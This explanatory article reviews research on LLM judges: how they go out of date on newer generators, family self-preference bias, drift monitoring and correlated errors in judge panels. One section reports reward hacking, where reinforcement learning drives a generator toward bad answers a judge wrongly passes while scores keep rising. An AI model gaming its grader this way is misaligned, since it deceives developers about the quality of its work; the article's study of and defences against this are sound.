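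### Newer generators

In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Singh and colleagues, most of them at Salesforce, studied the "shelf life" of dedicated judges, meaning how well they perform on new generators and new questions. Most of the tests use olympiad-style maths problems with known answers. A weak and a strong group of generators answered the same problems. Each weak generator solved 17% to 26% of them, and each strong generator solved 42% to 50%. Each pair of solutions contained one right and one wrong solution from the same generator, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising the better model's style.

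The researchers trained the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B as judges, with GPT-4o as the teacher. They trained each one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and with both. A judge got credit for a pair of solutions only if it picked the right one in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

Let J_weak be a judge trained on the weak group's answers, and Acc_strong(J_weak) its accuracy on the strong group's answers. The three main measures are

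FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

FutureProof is the change in accuracy when an old judge grades answers from stronger generators. RefreshAdvantage is the gain in accuracy on those generators from retraining the judge on their answers, and BackCompatibility is how much that retraining changes accuracy on the old generators. The table gives all three in percentage points.

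| Judge | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Ministral-8B, both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
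| Mistral-24B, both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 |

Every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Most of the drop probably occurs because strong models' answers are harder for any of these models to judge, not because the training data is old. The same base models without any judge training lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, and their average loss was 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges.

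The gains from retraining are better evidence that training data goes out of date. Retraining on strong models' answers helped in all nine cases, by 4.1 points on average, but the retrained judges lost an average of 1.1 points on the old generators' answers. They should have improved there too if the strong models' answers were simply better training data, so judges seem to do best on the kind of answers they trained on.

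Singh and colleagues also tried an update that took less compute, giving the old DPO judges one more pass of training on the new answers. On strong models' answers, the updated judges were about 4 points less accurate than judges retrained from scratch, and two of the three had barely improved. Singh and colleagues describe the result as a more balanced adaptation, but on these figures the update is a poor substitute for retraining. A longer update might have done better, since the retrained judges had three passes over the new answers.

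*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why stronger models are harder to judge. In it, 15 prompted judges marked single answers to questions on maths, general knowledge and reasoning. As the generators got stronger, the judges' specificity fell substantially, while their sensitivity rose only slightly. With strong generators, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful for filtering out wrong answers than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar pattern on frontier maths, where GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all best at catching errors made by Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

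If a judge's specificity is lower on a new generator's answers, the generator looks better than it is. The earlier judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, passes 60% of an old generator's answers when half of them are good. If a new generator gives 60% good answers but makes subtler mistakes that lower the judge's specificity to 0.5, the judge passes 0.54 + 0.20 = 74%. If the developer corrects this with the old error rates, the estimated share of good answers is (0.74 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 73%, so a true improvement of 10 points would appear to be 23.

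### New questions

Singh and colleagues tested judges on unfamiliar questions by collecting new solutions to problems from the training data and to unseen problems from the same collection. They compared 18 judges, covering each combination of base model, recipe, and weak or strong training answers. Seventeen did worse on the unseen problems, by 2.1 to 10.2 points. The three largest drops were in versions of Mistral-24B, the biggest model.

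Here the untrained models' accuracy on the two sets of problems differed by less than 2 points, so the unseen problems weren't much harder. Training must have created most of the gap, probably because the judges partly memorised which final answers were right.

Memorisation inflates the scores on familiar problems, but training also improved scores on unseen ones. Mistral-24B scored 38% on unseen problems without training and 71% after training with both methods on strong models' answers. The trained judge scored 81% on familiar problems, but a developer deploying it should expect 71%, and only on problems similar to those tested. Validation on a public benchmark can therefore mislead if the judge's training data includes the benchmark's questions.

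The new problems in this test were still olympiad maths. Zhou and colleagues found that when questions also become harder, judges recognise fewer of the right answers (lower sensitivity), while their ability to catch wrong ones shows no clear trend. Stronger generators mainly lower specificity, so a developer who tests a new model on a new, harder benchmark may see both sensitivity and specificity fall.

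Singh and colleagues repeated the tests with two of the base models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 fields, to see how quickly judges go out of date in subjects other than maths. The judges lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points on stronger models' answers, and retraining them gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. Strong models may make more hard-to-spot mistakes on problems that require a lot of reasoning.

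Both datasets have answer keys, so the study doesn't show how well a judge of tone or helpfulness would grade new generators. On such tasks, a new model may write in a new style, and readers' tastes may change as they get used to it. The generators are from 2024 and early 2025, and the best of them solved only half of the maths problems. The effect could be larger or smaller for a judge grading models that solve nearly all of them.

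### Generators trained to please the judge

Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn rewards more common. When the reward is a judge's score, those outputs include bad answers that the judge accepts, so even a kind of bad answer that was rare at first can come to dominate the model's outputs.

In this example, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 grades a generator that gives good answers half the time. 1% of the generator's answers are bad ones of a kind that the judge always passes. The judge passes 90% of the good answers and about 29% of the other bad ones. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies each kind of answer's share by its pass rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

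| Rounds of training | Answers the judge passes | Answers that are good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | 90% | 96% |
| 40 | 96% | 42% |
| 60 | 99% | 8% |

Training first removes the ordinary bad answers, as intended. Soon almost every remaining answer is either good or in the blind spot. The judge passes 90% of the good answers and 100% of the blind-spot answers, so further training replaces good answers with blind-spot ones while the judge's scores keep rising. A validation sample of 200 answers from the original generator would have included only about two from the blind spot, too few to affect the judge's measured accuracy.

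Real training is more complicated and may stop before any decline. But in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed the same pattern of judge scores rising while quality, as measured by a stronger judge, fell. They studied requests with no answer key and used gpt-oss-120b, a large open OpenAI model, as the reference judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores.

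Some of these were non-reasoning judges, which output only a score, and others were reasoning judges, which write out their thinking first. The researchers trained the reasoning judges to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. They then used the judges' scores as rewards to train three small generators for up to 1,200 steps. Both the training judge and the reference judge scored the generators' answers to 1,000 new requests.

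Most generators ended at or near the maximum score of 9 from their training judges, whichever kind of judge had trained them. But the reference judge's scores for generators trained with non-reasoning judges peaked and then fell, and a larger training judge only delayed the fall. Its scores for generators trained with 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept rising, most steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

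The judges' agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test set didn't predict these results. The table shows that agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect), alongside the generators' final level under the reference judge.

| Judge supplying the rewards | Agreement | Generators' final scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B non-reasoning, with a rubric for each request | 0.90 | Low |
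| 8B reasoning | 0.89 | High |
| 14B non-reasoning | 0.88 | Low |
| 8B reasoning, without copied reasoning | 0.86 | Low |
| 4B reasoning | 0.86 | High |
| 4B reasoning, without copied reasoning | 0.85 | Low |

The judge with the highest agreement provided poor rewards for training, while one ranked near the bottom on agreement apparently provided good ones. Training led the generators to produce answers unlike any in the test set, which contained ordinary answers from other models.

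The high scores also came partly from exploiting the judges rather than from better answers. The reference judge had supplied the labels and reasoning for the judges it was checking, so its scores were not independent evidence of quality. Without human ratings, the study can't show how good the final answers were.

Agnihotri and Kapoor got a more encouraging result on maths problems, where an answer key provides an independent check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, for 100 steps, using their judge's probability that an answer is correct as the reward. The judge did not see the answer key. For comparison, they trained separate copies of the model with several other rewards, then tested every version on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

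| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Token probabilities from the judge's base model | 75.5% |
| The judge's probabilities | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward hardly helped, so the improvement came from the judge's information rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The judge also stayed fairly well calibrated as the generator changed. On the answers produced during training, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the base model's token probabilities. The average reward it gave stayed 4 to 6 points below the generator's true accuracy throughout training. If the generator had been learning to exploit the judge, the reward should have risen relative to accuracy.

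However, better calibration didn't clearly produce a better generator. The lead over the base model's token probabilities was 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1. The judge also did less well when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the generator only on the 1,758 problems it usually got wrong, where the judge was overconfident (0.28 on average, against a true 0.17). The generator reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when trained on the same problems with the answer key, though this difference could be chance.

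The overconfidence probably came from the harder questions rather than from exploitation, since the share of wrong answers the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10% throughout. Agnihotri and Kapoor had calibrated the judge on 1,024 answers to problems of mixed difficulty, and that calibration no longer fitted when 83% of the answers were wrong. They suggest recalibrating on about a hundred hard problems, but haven't tested this.

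Both researchers work for FuturixAI, which built the judge, so an independent repeat would be valuable. They ran each reward only once and only on maths. Their judge has about 26 billion weights and the generator only 1.7 billion, so the generator may have been too weak to find answers that the judge wrongly rewards within 100 steps. The largest changes in Liu and colleagues' experiment came much later in training. Together the studies don't establish that calibration prevents exploitation, because they also differ in tasks, judges and length of training.

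### When to revalidate

A judge's age is a poor guide to when it needs checking. In Singh and colleagues' study, Ministral-8B was in the weak group although it came out a month after Qwen2.5-7B, which was in the strong group. Events that could change the judge's error rates are better reasons to recheck it, and different events require different labels.

| Trigger | What to check | Labels needed |
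| --- | --- | --- |
| A new generator or version | Specificity above all | A random sample of its answers, plus extra bad ones |
| Harder or different questions | Sensitivity above all, and calibration | Answers to questions absent from the judge's training data |
| Using the judge to train a generator | Both error rates, repeatedly | The generator's current answers, with labels from people or an answer key |
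| A new judge version, prompt or software | Whether the judge's scores have changed | No new ones; rescore old labelled items |
| No known change | The average gap between judge and human scores | A small random sample of recent answers |

Sample size limits what a check can detect. In the example where specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5, a random sample of 50 answers from the new generator would contain about 20 bad ones, enough to measure specificity only to within about 22 points. A sample of 200 would contain about 80 bad answers and narrow the margin to 11 points. Adding known bad answers narrows the margin with less work.

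In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose a rule for deciding whether to reuse an old correction to a judge's scores. A developer first uses labelled answers to learn a correction that converts the judge's scores into estimates of the true scores. For each new model or time period, the developer labels a small sample and tests whether the estimates are right on average. If they are, the developer keeps using the correction. Otherwise, the developer fits a new one or stops making claims about the model's absolute score.

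The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The original score conversion worked for a copy of the original model, a premium model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful model, and the check detected the failure. But the labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment didn't measure how well the converted scores match human opinion.

Passing this check supports only the average score. In the example of the two generators, the old conversion would count 75% of passed answers and 12.5% of failed ones as good. It would estimate the new generator's score at 59%, close to the true 60%, because the extra good answers offset the judge's lower specificity. The check would probably pass, even though the judge now accepts 50% of bad answers instead of 30%. A team that uses the judge to filter individual answers therefore needs to measure specificity directly.

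During training, developers need to check the generator's answers against labels at regular intervals, because quality may rise before it falls. These labels must stay out of the reward, or the generator could learn to exploit them too. Fifty labels would be enough to reveal the decline at round 40 of the simple model, where the judge passes 96% of answers but only 42% are good. Detecting smaller declines takes more labels. Developers need to take similar care when a judge chooses which answers users see, because every bad answer that reaches users is one the judge accepted.

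A judge that runs on a company's servers can also change without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, suggests keeping a fixed set of human-labeled items, called anchors, and rescoring them with the current judge at regular intervals. Changes in the model being graded can't affect the anchors, so a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels means the judge has changed.

Repeated checks need a statistical test that accounts for the repetition. A common approach is to run an ordinary significance test on recent scores after each new item, but each test adds another chance of a false alarm. When Li tried this with judges that hadn't changed, 75% of runs produced at least one false alarm.

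Li's method instead keeps a running product that starts at 1. Each rescored anchor multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 if the judge hasn't changed and tends to be larger if it has. If the judge hasn't changed, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the threshold of 20, however often someone checks it. The threshold is higher when the judge scores several criteria. In Li's experiments, the method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs.

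An organisation that runs a dedicated judge on its own machines controls when the weights change, so it can wait to rescore the anchors until it changes the model, prompt or software. Rescoring requires no new human labels, but it can't detect problems with new generators or questions, because the anchors stay the same.

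## Why judges favour models from their own family

Rescoring old answers can reveal that a judge has changed, but not that it scored one developer's models too generously from the start. A judge shows self-preference when it scores its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same bias towards related models, as when a Qwen judge overrates answers from another Qwen model.

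A judge that often picks models from its own family isn't necessarily biased. If a Qwen model correctly answers the bookstore problem with $280 and a Llama model answers $295, a Qwen judge should pick the Qwen answer. A judge from a strong family will often be right to pick that family's models, so their win rate alone can't show favouritism.

Early research focused on self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could recognise their own text and tended to prefer it. A preference for models from the same family needs a broader explanation, because the judge didn't write the text it favours.

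### Four families judging one another

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) measured family preference with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts, which gave six pairs of answers per prompt. A judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge saw its own answers. The researchers averaged the two orders, so an answer scored 1 if it won in both and 0.5 if it won in only one.

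The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average score of 0.620. Each comparison divides one point between two answers, so a judge's averages for the four families must add up to 2, and the Qwen judge gave the other three families an average of 0.460. The gap of 0.160 overstates the judge's favouritism, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four families'. The Llama, Gemma and Yi judges also gave them a high average, 0.544, so the Qwen judge scored them only 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076 higher than the other judges did.

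The Yi judge scored its own family's answers at 0.497, while the other judges scored them at only 0.421. It therefore favoured its own family by 0.076, as much as the Qwen judge did. Yi was the weakest family, which hid this bias: even the inflated score was about the same as the 0.501 the Yi judge gave the other families.

The general problem is easiest to see in symbols. Let P(j, c) be the average score that judge j gives family c:

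P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c)

Here b(c) is how far family c's general strength lies above or below average, and γ(j, c) is any extra support from that particular judge. For a family f, comparing one judge's scores for different families gives

(4/3) · [b(f) + γ(f, f)]

while comparing different judges' scores for the same family gives

(4/3) · γ(f, f)

Only a comparison that keeps the graded family fixed and changes the judge removes the effect of the family's strength. The table shows both comparisons in percentage points, with small differences due to rounding.

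| Family | Score from its own judge | Average from the other judges | Same judge, own family minus others | Same family, own judge minus others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.4 | +7.6 |

Across the four families, the comparison within one judge correlated at 0.95 with the families' ability, so it mostly measured ability. The corrected comparison shows that judges in every family favour their own family's models, by 3.4 to 8.4 points depending on the family and by 6.7 points overall (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4).

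The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Awuni and colleagues repeated the analysis in 72 ways, varying the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges, and got estimates from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Leaving out the Qwen judge lowered the main estimate to 3.7. Position bias also lowers the estimate. The judges reversed their verdict on 55% of pairs when the order changed, and these pairs count as draws, so they can't show favouritism. On the remaining pairs the preference was 21.1 points, but this isn't a fair estimate for all four judges because those that reversed less often contribute disproportionately to it.

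### Deserved or merely familiar

If a Qwen judge scores Qwen's answers higher than other judges do, that doesn't prove it is biased. It might interpret those answers more accurately and detect merits that the others miss.

To test whether people also prefer the answers that related judges favour, Awuni and colleagues had graduate-level researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They dropped one of the three annotators under quality rules set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. On the 248 pairs with complete data, the log-odds of a judge supporting an answer were 0.370 higher when the answer came from a model in the judge's own family. If people shared the judges' preference, adding the human verdicts to the analysis should have lowered this figure, but it rose slightly, to 0.382.

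This is good evidence against a large quality difference that people can see, but it can't exclude a subtle one. The two annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs, and human readers can overlook a factual error that a judge model catches. All the prompts were also open-ended, and more of the preference may be deserved on tasks with checkable answers. Awuni and colleagues cite Wei-Lin Chen and others' *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), which showed that some self-preference on such tasks reflects better answers.

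Judges may also favour answers from their own family because the text is more familiar to them. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, and these probabilities are higher when the text is more predictable to the model. Awuni and colleagues recorded the probabilities each judge assigned to the tokens in the first 400 characters of every answer. A typical token had a probability of about 0.50 when the answer came from the judge's own family and about 0.25 when it came from another family.

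The judges also tended to favour the more predictable answer. With controls for quality, length and other differences, sharing a family with the judge raised the log-odds of support by 0.299. Adding predictability to the analysis cut this coefficient to 0.116, so predictability statistically accounts for 61% of it.

The 61% doesn't measure how much of the bias familiarity causes. A judge and a model trained on similar data may share both a way of writing and a view of what makes a good answer, so the judge would find the text familiar and also approve of it without one causing the other. Coefficients in this kind of model can also shift when researchers add a variable, even if that variable explains none of the original effect. A direct test would vary how predictable the answers are to the judge while keeping their quality the same.

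### Whether more capable judges are fairer

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did not find that more capable judges rely less on familiarity, even though such judges are better at recognising quality. They looked for this pattern in 20 models, from a 3B Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*.

The models answered 100 requests. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer out of 10, and the researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equally good. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, with each pair presented in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a large open model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74% of pairs. As a baseline, the researchers gave it pairs of answers written by other models and chose one answer in each pair as the target.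 LongCat picked the target both times in 43% of these pairs, so its self-preference was 31 percentage points.

Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine marked them down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down the most, by 23 points. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its skill at judging predicted its bias. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the difference was large. Of these, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four marked them down by more than 8, and three were close to neutral. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a self-preference of 23 points, while an earlier version, DeepSeek-V3-0324, had 2.

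The baseline does not fully remove the effect of general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Each answer in a baseline pair is the target once, so the baseline always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever the judge's preferences. If LongCat writes in a style that most judges prefer, it will often pick its own answers for that reason, and the method will count this as self-preference. The same mistake made the Qwen judge look so biased in the four-family data, although matching on quality should reduce it here. Having the other 19 models judge the same pairs would show how much of LongCat's preference they share.

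The study is therefore weak evidence about any one model, and it doesn't establish that stronger models are more biased. But nothing in it suggests that greater capability removes the bias. In the four-family study, the large judges (27 to 72 billion weights) had a family preference of 6.7 points, compared with 4.6 for the small ones (7 to 9 billion).

### Mixed results and small effects

Mikhailov and colleagues also measured favouritism on PRIMEAPE, their set of answer pairs in seven languages. They checked whether a judge favoured answers from its own family more than the human annotators and unrelated judges did on the same comparisons. The judge did so in nine of twelve combinations of judge and generator, by 5.2 to 11.0 points. GPT-5's preference for answers from GPT-4 was the largest.

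Some judges mark down their own answers or those of another model in their family. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but marked GPT-4's down by 7.0. Llama 3.3 70B marked its own answers down by 3.2 points, and Yang and colleagues also found that it marked itself down, by 15 points. Adjusting every judge's scores by the same amount would therefore make some judges less fair.

Favouritism was strongest on the criteria that depend most on taste, averaging 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness, compared with 1.7 for safety. Rubrics reduce the room for taste only if their criteria are concrete. According to Mikhailov and colleagues, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found more self-preference on subjective rubrics, such as tone, than on those easier to verify, such as following instructions.

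Some studies have found little or no family bias. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026), Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges compared feedback written by smaller models from the same three families. The judges showed only minor family biases, which a majority vote reduced further.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found no sign that judges favoured models from their own family. They used answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, some written by models from the same families as judges in the study. For each question, they measured how much higher a judge rated the answer from its own family than the other answers, then subtracted the same difference in the human ratings and in the other judges' ratings. The remaining difference was at most 0.035 standard deviations,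 with no p-value below 0.58.

This design is sound, but it may not have been precise enough. A difference of 0.035 with a p-value of at least 0.58 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.12 standard deviations or more. The 6.7 points in the four-family study are about 0.2 standard deviations on that study's scale, so the test could easily have missed a preference half as large. The judges' scores on these questions also correlated only about 0.09 with human ratings, and favouritism is hard to detect in scores that are mostly noise.

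*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models respond to 500 prompts that involve risks to children. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged the answers, including their own. The researchers charted every model's failure rate under each judge and saw no strong sign of favouritism. The failure rates ran from 2% to 58%, so differences between the tested models could easily hide a bias of a few percentage points in such a chart.

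In a regression on 7,489 individual verdicts, with separate terms for each judge's strictness and each generator's quality, the log-odds of failing an answer fell by 0.350 when a judge graded its own family. An answer with a 30% chance of failing under a judge from another family would have about a 23% chance under an equally strict judge from its own. The regression has no term for the individual prompt, so its p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹ probably overstates the certainty. But the effect is close in size to the 0.299 from the four-family study, even though these judges are frontier models released in 2026.

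To detect a small preference, researchers must have every judge grade every family, so that they can separate favouritism from the judges' strictness and the models' quality. The number of prompts matters just as much. With 194 prompts, the margin of error for a single family in Awuni and colleagues' study was about 2.7 points. When they repeated the experiment with smaller judges and only 66 prompts, the overall preference was almost the same, at 6.6 points, but the separate results for Qwen and Llama were no longer statistically significant. Halving a margin of error takes four times the data, so measuring a preference of 2 points in one family would take close to 800 prompts.

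### Dedicated judges built on Qwen or Llama

Most dedicated judges are built on a model from a family they will later grade. J1, SFR-Judge and CompassJudger-2 all have versions built on Llama or Qwen, and SFR-Judge and CompassJudger-2 also had a teacher from the same family as their base model. But the judges that Awuni, Yang, Mikhailov, Krishna-Kumar and Stahl tested for favouritism were all prompted to judge rather than trained to, so we can only infer whether a dedicated judge inherits its base model's family preference.

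If familiarity drives the preference, a dedicated judge probably inherits much of it. Its training starts from weights that already make its family's text predictable, and learning to write evaluations should not make that text less familiar. A teacher model from the same family could add to the problem, because the verdicts the judge learns to copy may carry the teacher's own bias.

Reference labels can counteract a judge's bias towards its own family, but only if the training data includes the right pairs. The judge loses reward for this bias when a model from its own family wrote the worse answer and a model from another family wrote the better one. When the same generator wrote both answers, as in the experiments by Singh and colleagues on the shelf life of judges, favouring a family can't change the verdict, so training can't discourage it. FARE's training answers came from 12 generators,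 which gives training more chances to correct the bias if the pairs mix families.

Mukherjee and colleagues give some reason to doubt that ordinary training would be enough. They trained judges from three open models on human labels and compared the judges' scores before and after training. At most 3.5% of the change moved the scores towards the human ratings. Most of the rest either exaggerated the judge's existing ranking or reshuffled it in ways unrelated to those ratings. One of the three base models, sarvam-m, had also written some of the answers, which is partly why the researchers tested for favouritism. Their summary gives a single result per family, so it doesn't separate trained judges from untrained ones.

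A direct test would take fairly little work. Developers could have a dedicated judge, the base model it was trained from, and judges from other families grade the same answers from several families, then compare how much the dedicated judge and its base model favour their own family. They could also check whether the dedicated judge still assigns higher probability to text from its own family. This second check needs no labels, only the judge's token probabilities, which anyone with the weights can compute.

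### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is to exclude judges related to the models they grade. This works best when a single judge, unrelated to any of the generators, grades them all. If developers instead remove each generator's relatives from a panel, different judges will grade different generators, and removing a strict judge can raise a model's score as much as including a relative would. For a dedicated judge, developers need to check both the base model and the teacher, since a judge with a Llama base and a GPT-4 teacher is related to both families.

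Excluding related judges can also remove the best judge. *CAREBench* combines the scores of three judges and gives Claude Opus 4.6 a weight of 70%, because that combination agreed best with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 compared with 0.50 for equal weights. Claude models also had the lowest failure rates on the benchmark, which could reflect bias in the Opus judge. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues recalculated the results without Opus as a judge, and Opus 4.6 still had a relatively low failure rate. Reporting results with and without the related judge is a reasonable compromise when no unrelated judge is as accurate.

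A balanced panel keeps judges related to the graded models but includes only one from each family. If the Gemma judge gives its relatives 8.4 extra points and the Llama judge gives its own 3.4, a panel of four reduces these bonuses to about 2.1 and 0.9, leaving Gemma an advantage of roughly 1 point. Awuni and colleagues found that panels with one judge related to one of the two competitors reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. But a panel is balanced only for the families it includes, and *CAREBench* also grades Grok and Kimi models, which have no relative among the judges. Balancing also can't correct mistakes that all the judges share.

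Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't help much, because a judge can favour familiar text without knowing its source. Developers could have a separate model rewrite all the answers in one style. This targets the likely cause, but the rewriting model might correct an error or introduce one, and the judge would be partly grading that model's work. Removing headings and bullet points is safer but leaves the wording unchanged. It's also unclear which features of style matter. In the four-family study, a general measure of similarity in meaning and style didn't predict the judges' verdicts, though it wouldn't have captured habits such as using lists or hedging. Before relying on a rewrite, developers could check whether it narrows the gap in predictability between families.

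Giving the judge a reference answer should reduce the bias when the question has a definite solution, because the judge then relies less on its own taste. The smaller bias on verifiable criteria is indirect evidence for this. The reference should come from an answer key or a person, because if a model from the judge's family writes it, the judge may reward answers that resemble it in style. For a condolence letter or a story, no single reference can determine which answer is better.

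Yang and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by changing the prompt. The judge had to pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five decided the verdict. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models that strongly favoured themselves, without much loss in their ability to recognise clearly better answers. The reduction was 70% for LongCat but averaged less than 20% for the other three. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

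These remedies matter most when human labels are too scarce to measure the judge's errors separately for each generator.

Developers of dedicated judges can also start from a model that has no relatives among the generators. Stahl and colleagues trained scalar reward models from ModernBERT, a small model designed to read and classify text rather than write answers. The reward models' scores correlated at 0.43 with people's ratings of how constructive a piece of feedback was, compared with 0.38 for a panel of prompted Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges. The task was narrow, and a reward model can still learn to favour one family's style from its training labels, but it doesn't start out familiar with a generator family's style, as a Qwen or Llama judge does.

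## Errors that judge and generator share

A judge built on a model unrelated to the generators has one less source of favouritism, but it can still share their errors. Suppose a user asks why medieval windows are often thicker at the bottom, and a generator answers that glass is a very slow liquid that has sagged over the centuries. This is a popular misconception, and the panes were uneven from the start. If the judge learned the same misconception from its training data, it will probably pass the answer. This error isn't favouritism, because the judge would pass the same answer from any model.

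### Independent and correlated errors

Two models' errors are independent if knowing that one model is wrong about an item doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong. The probability that both are wrong is then the product of their error rates.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a judge has the wrong answer to 15 and passes a generator's answer only if it matches the judge's own. Two generators each answer 80 questions correctly. Generator A was trained on data much like the judge's, and the judge shares 12 of its 20 mistakes. Generator B's mistakes are independent of the judge's, so the judge shares 15% of them, or 3 of 20.

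| | Generator A | Generator B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 80 | 80 |
| Correct answers the judge fails | 3 | 12 |
| Wrong answers the judge passes | 12 | 3 |
| Total passed | 89 | 71 |

The generators are equally good and the judge applies the same rule to both, yet A scores 18 points higher. If A came from the judge's family, the method that Awuni and colleagues used would count this lead as family preference. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style wouldn't reduce the lead, because the mistakes would remain.

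Error correlation, ρ, measures how much the judge's errors overlap with a generator's. Each model has a list with a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. It is 0.63 between this judge and generator A, and 0 between the judge and generator B.

Developers often add a second judge to catch the first one's mistakes, and the same correlation determines how well that works. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If two judges wrongly pass shares p₁ and p₂ of bad answers, the share that both pass is

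p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one judge passes 10% of bad answers and another passes 15%, both pass 1.5% of bad answers when their errors are independent and about 4.2% when the correlation is 0.25. The share can't exceed 10%, because the better judge passes no more than that. The second judge rejects 85% of the bad answers that the better judge passes when their errors are independent, 58% at a correlation of 0.25, and none in the worst case.

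### What a panel's votes are worth

For a panel of k judges with an average error correlation of ρ, a formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges that would carry about the same information:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Five judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.25 are equivalent to 5 / 2 = 2.5 independent judges. Adding more judges at that correlation can never make the panel equivalent to more than 1/ρ = 4 independent judges.

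Real panels do worse than they would if their judges' errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

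The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%, but a developer would need labels to identify the best judge.

Some of these errors may be defensible readings of sentences that people disagreed about. But when Kohli kept only the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent judges, and on RewardBench, which has definite answers, they were worth 2.0. Telling the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

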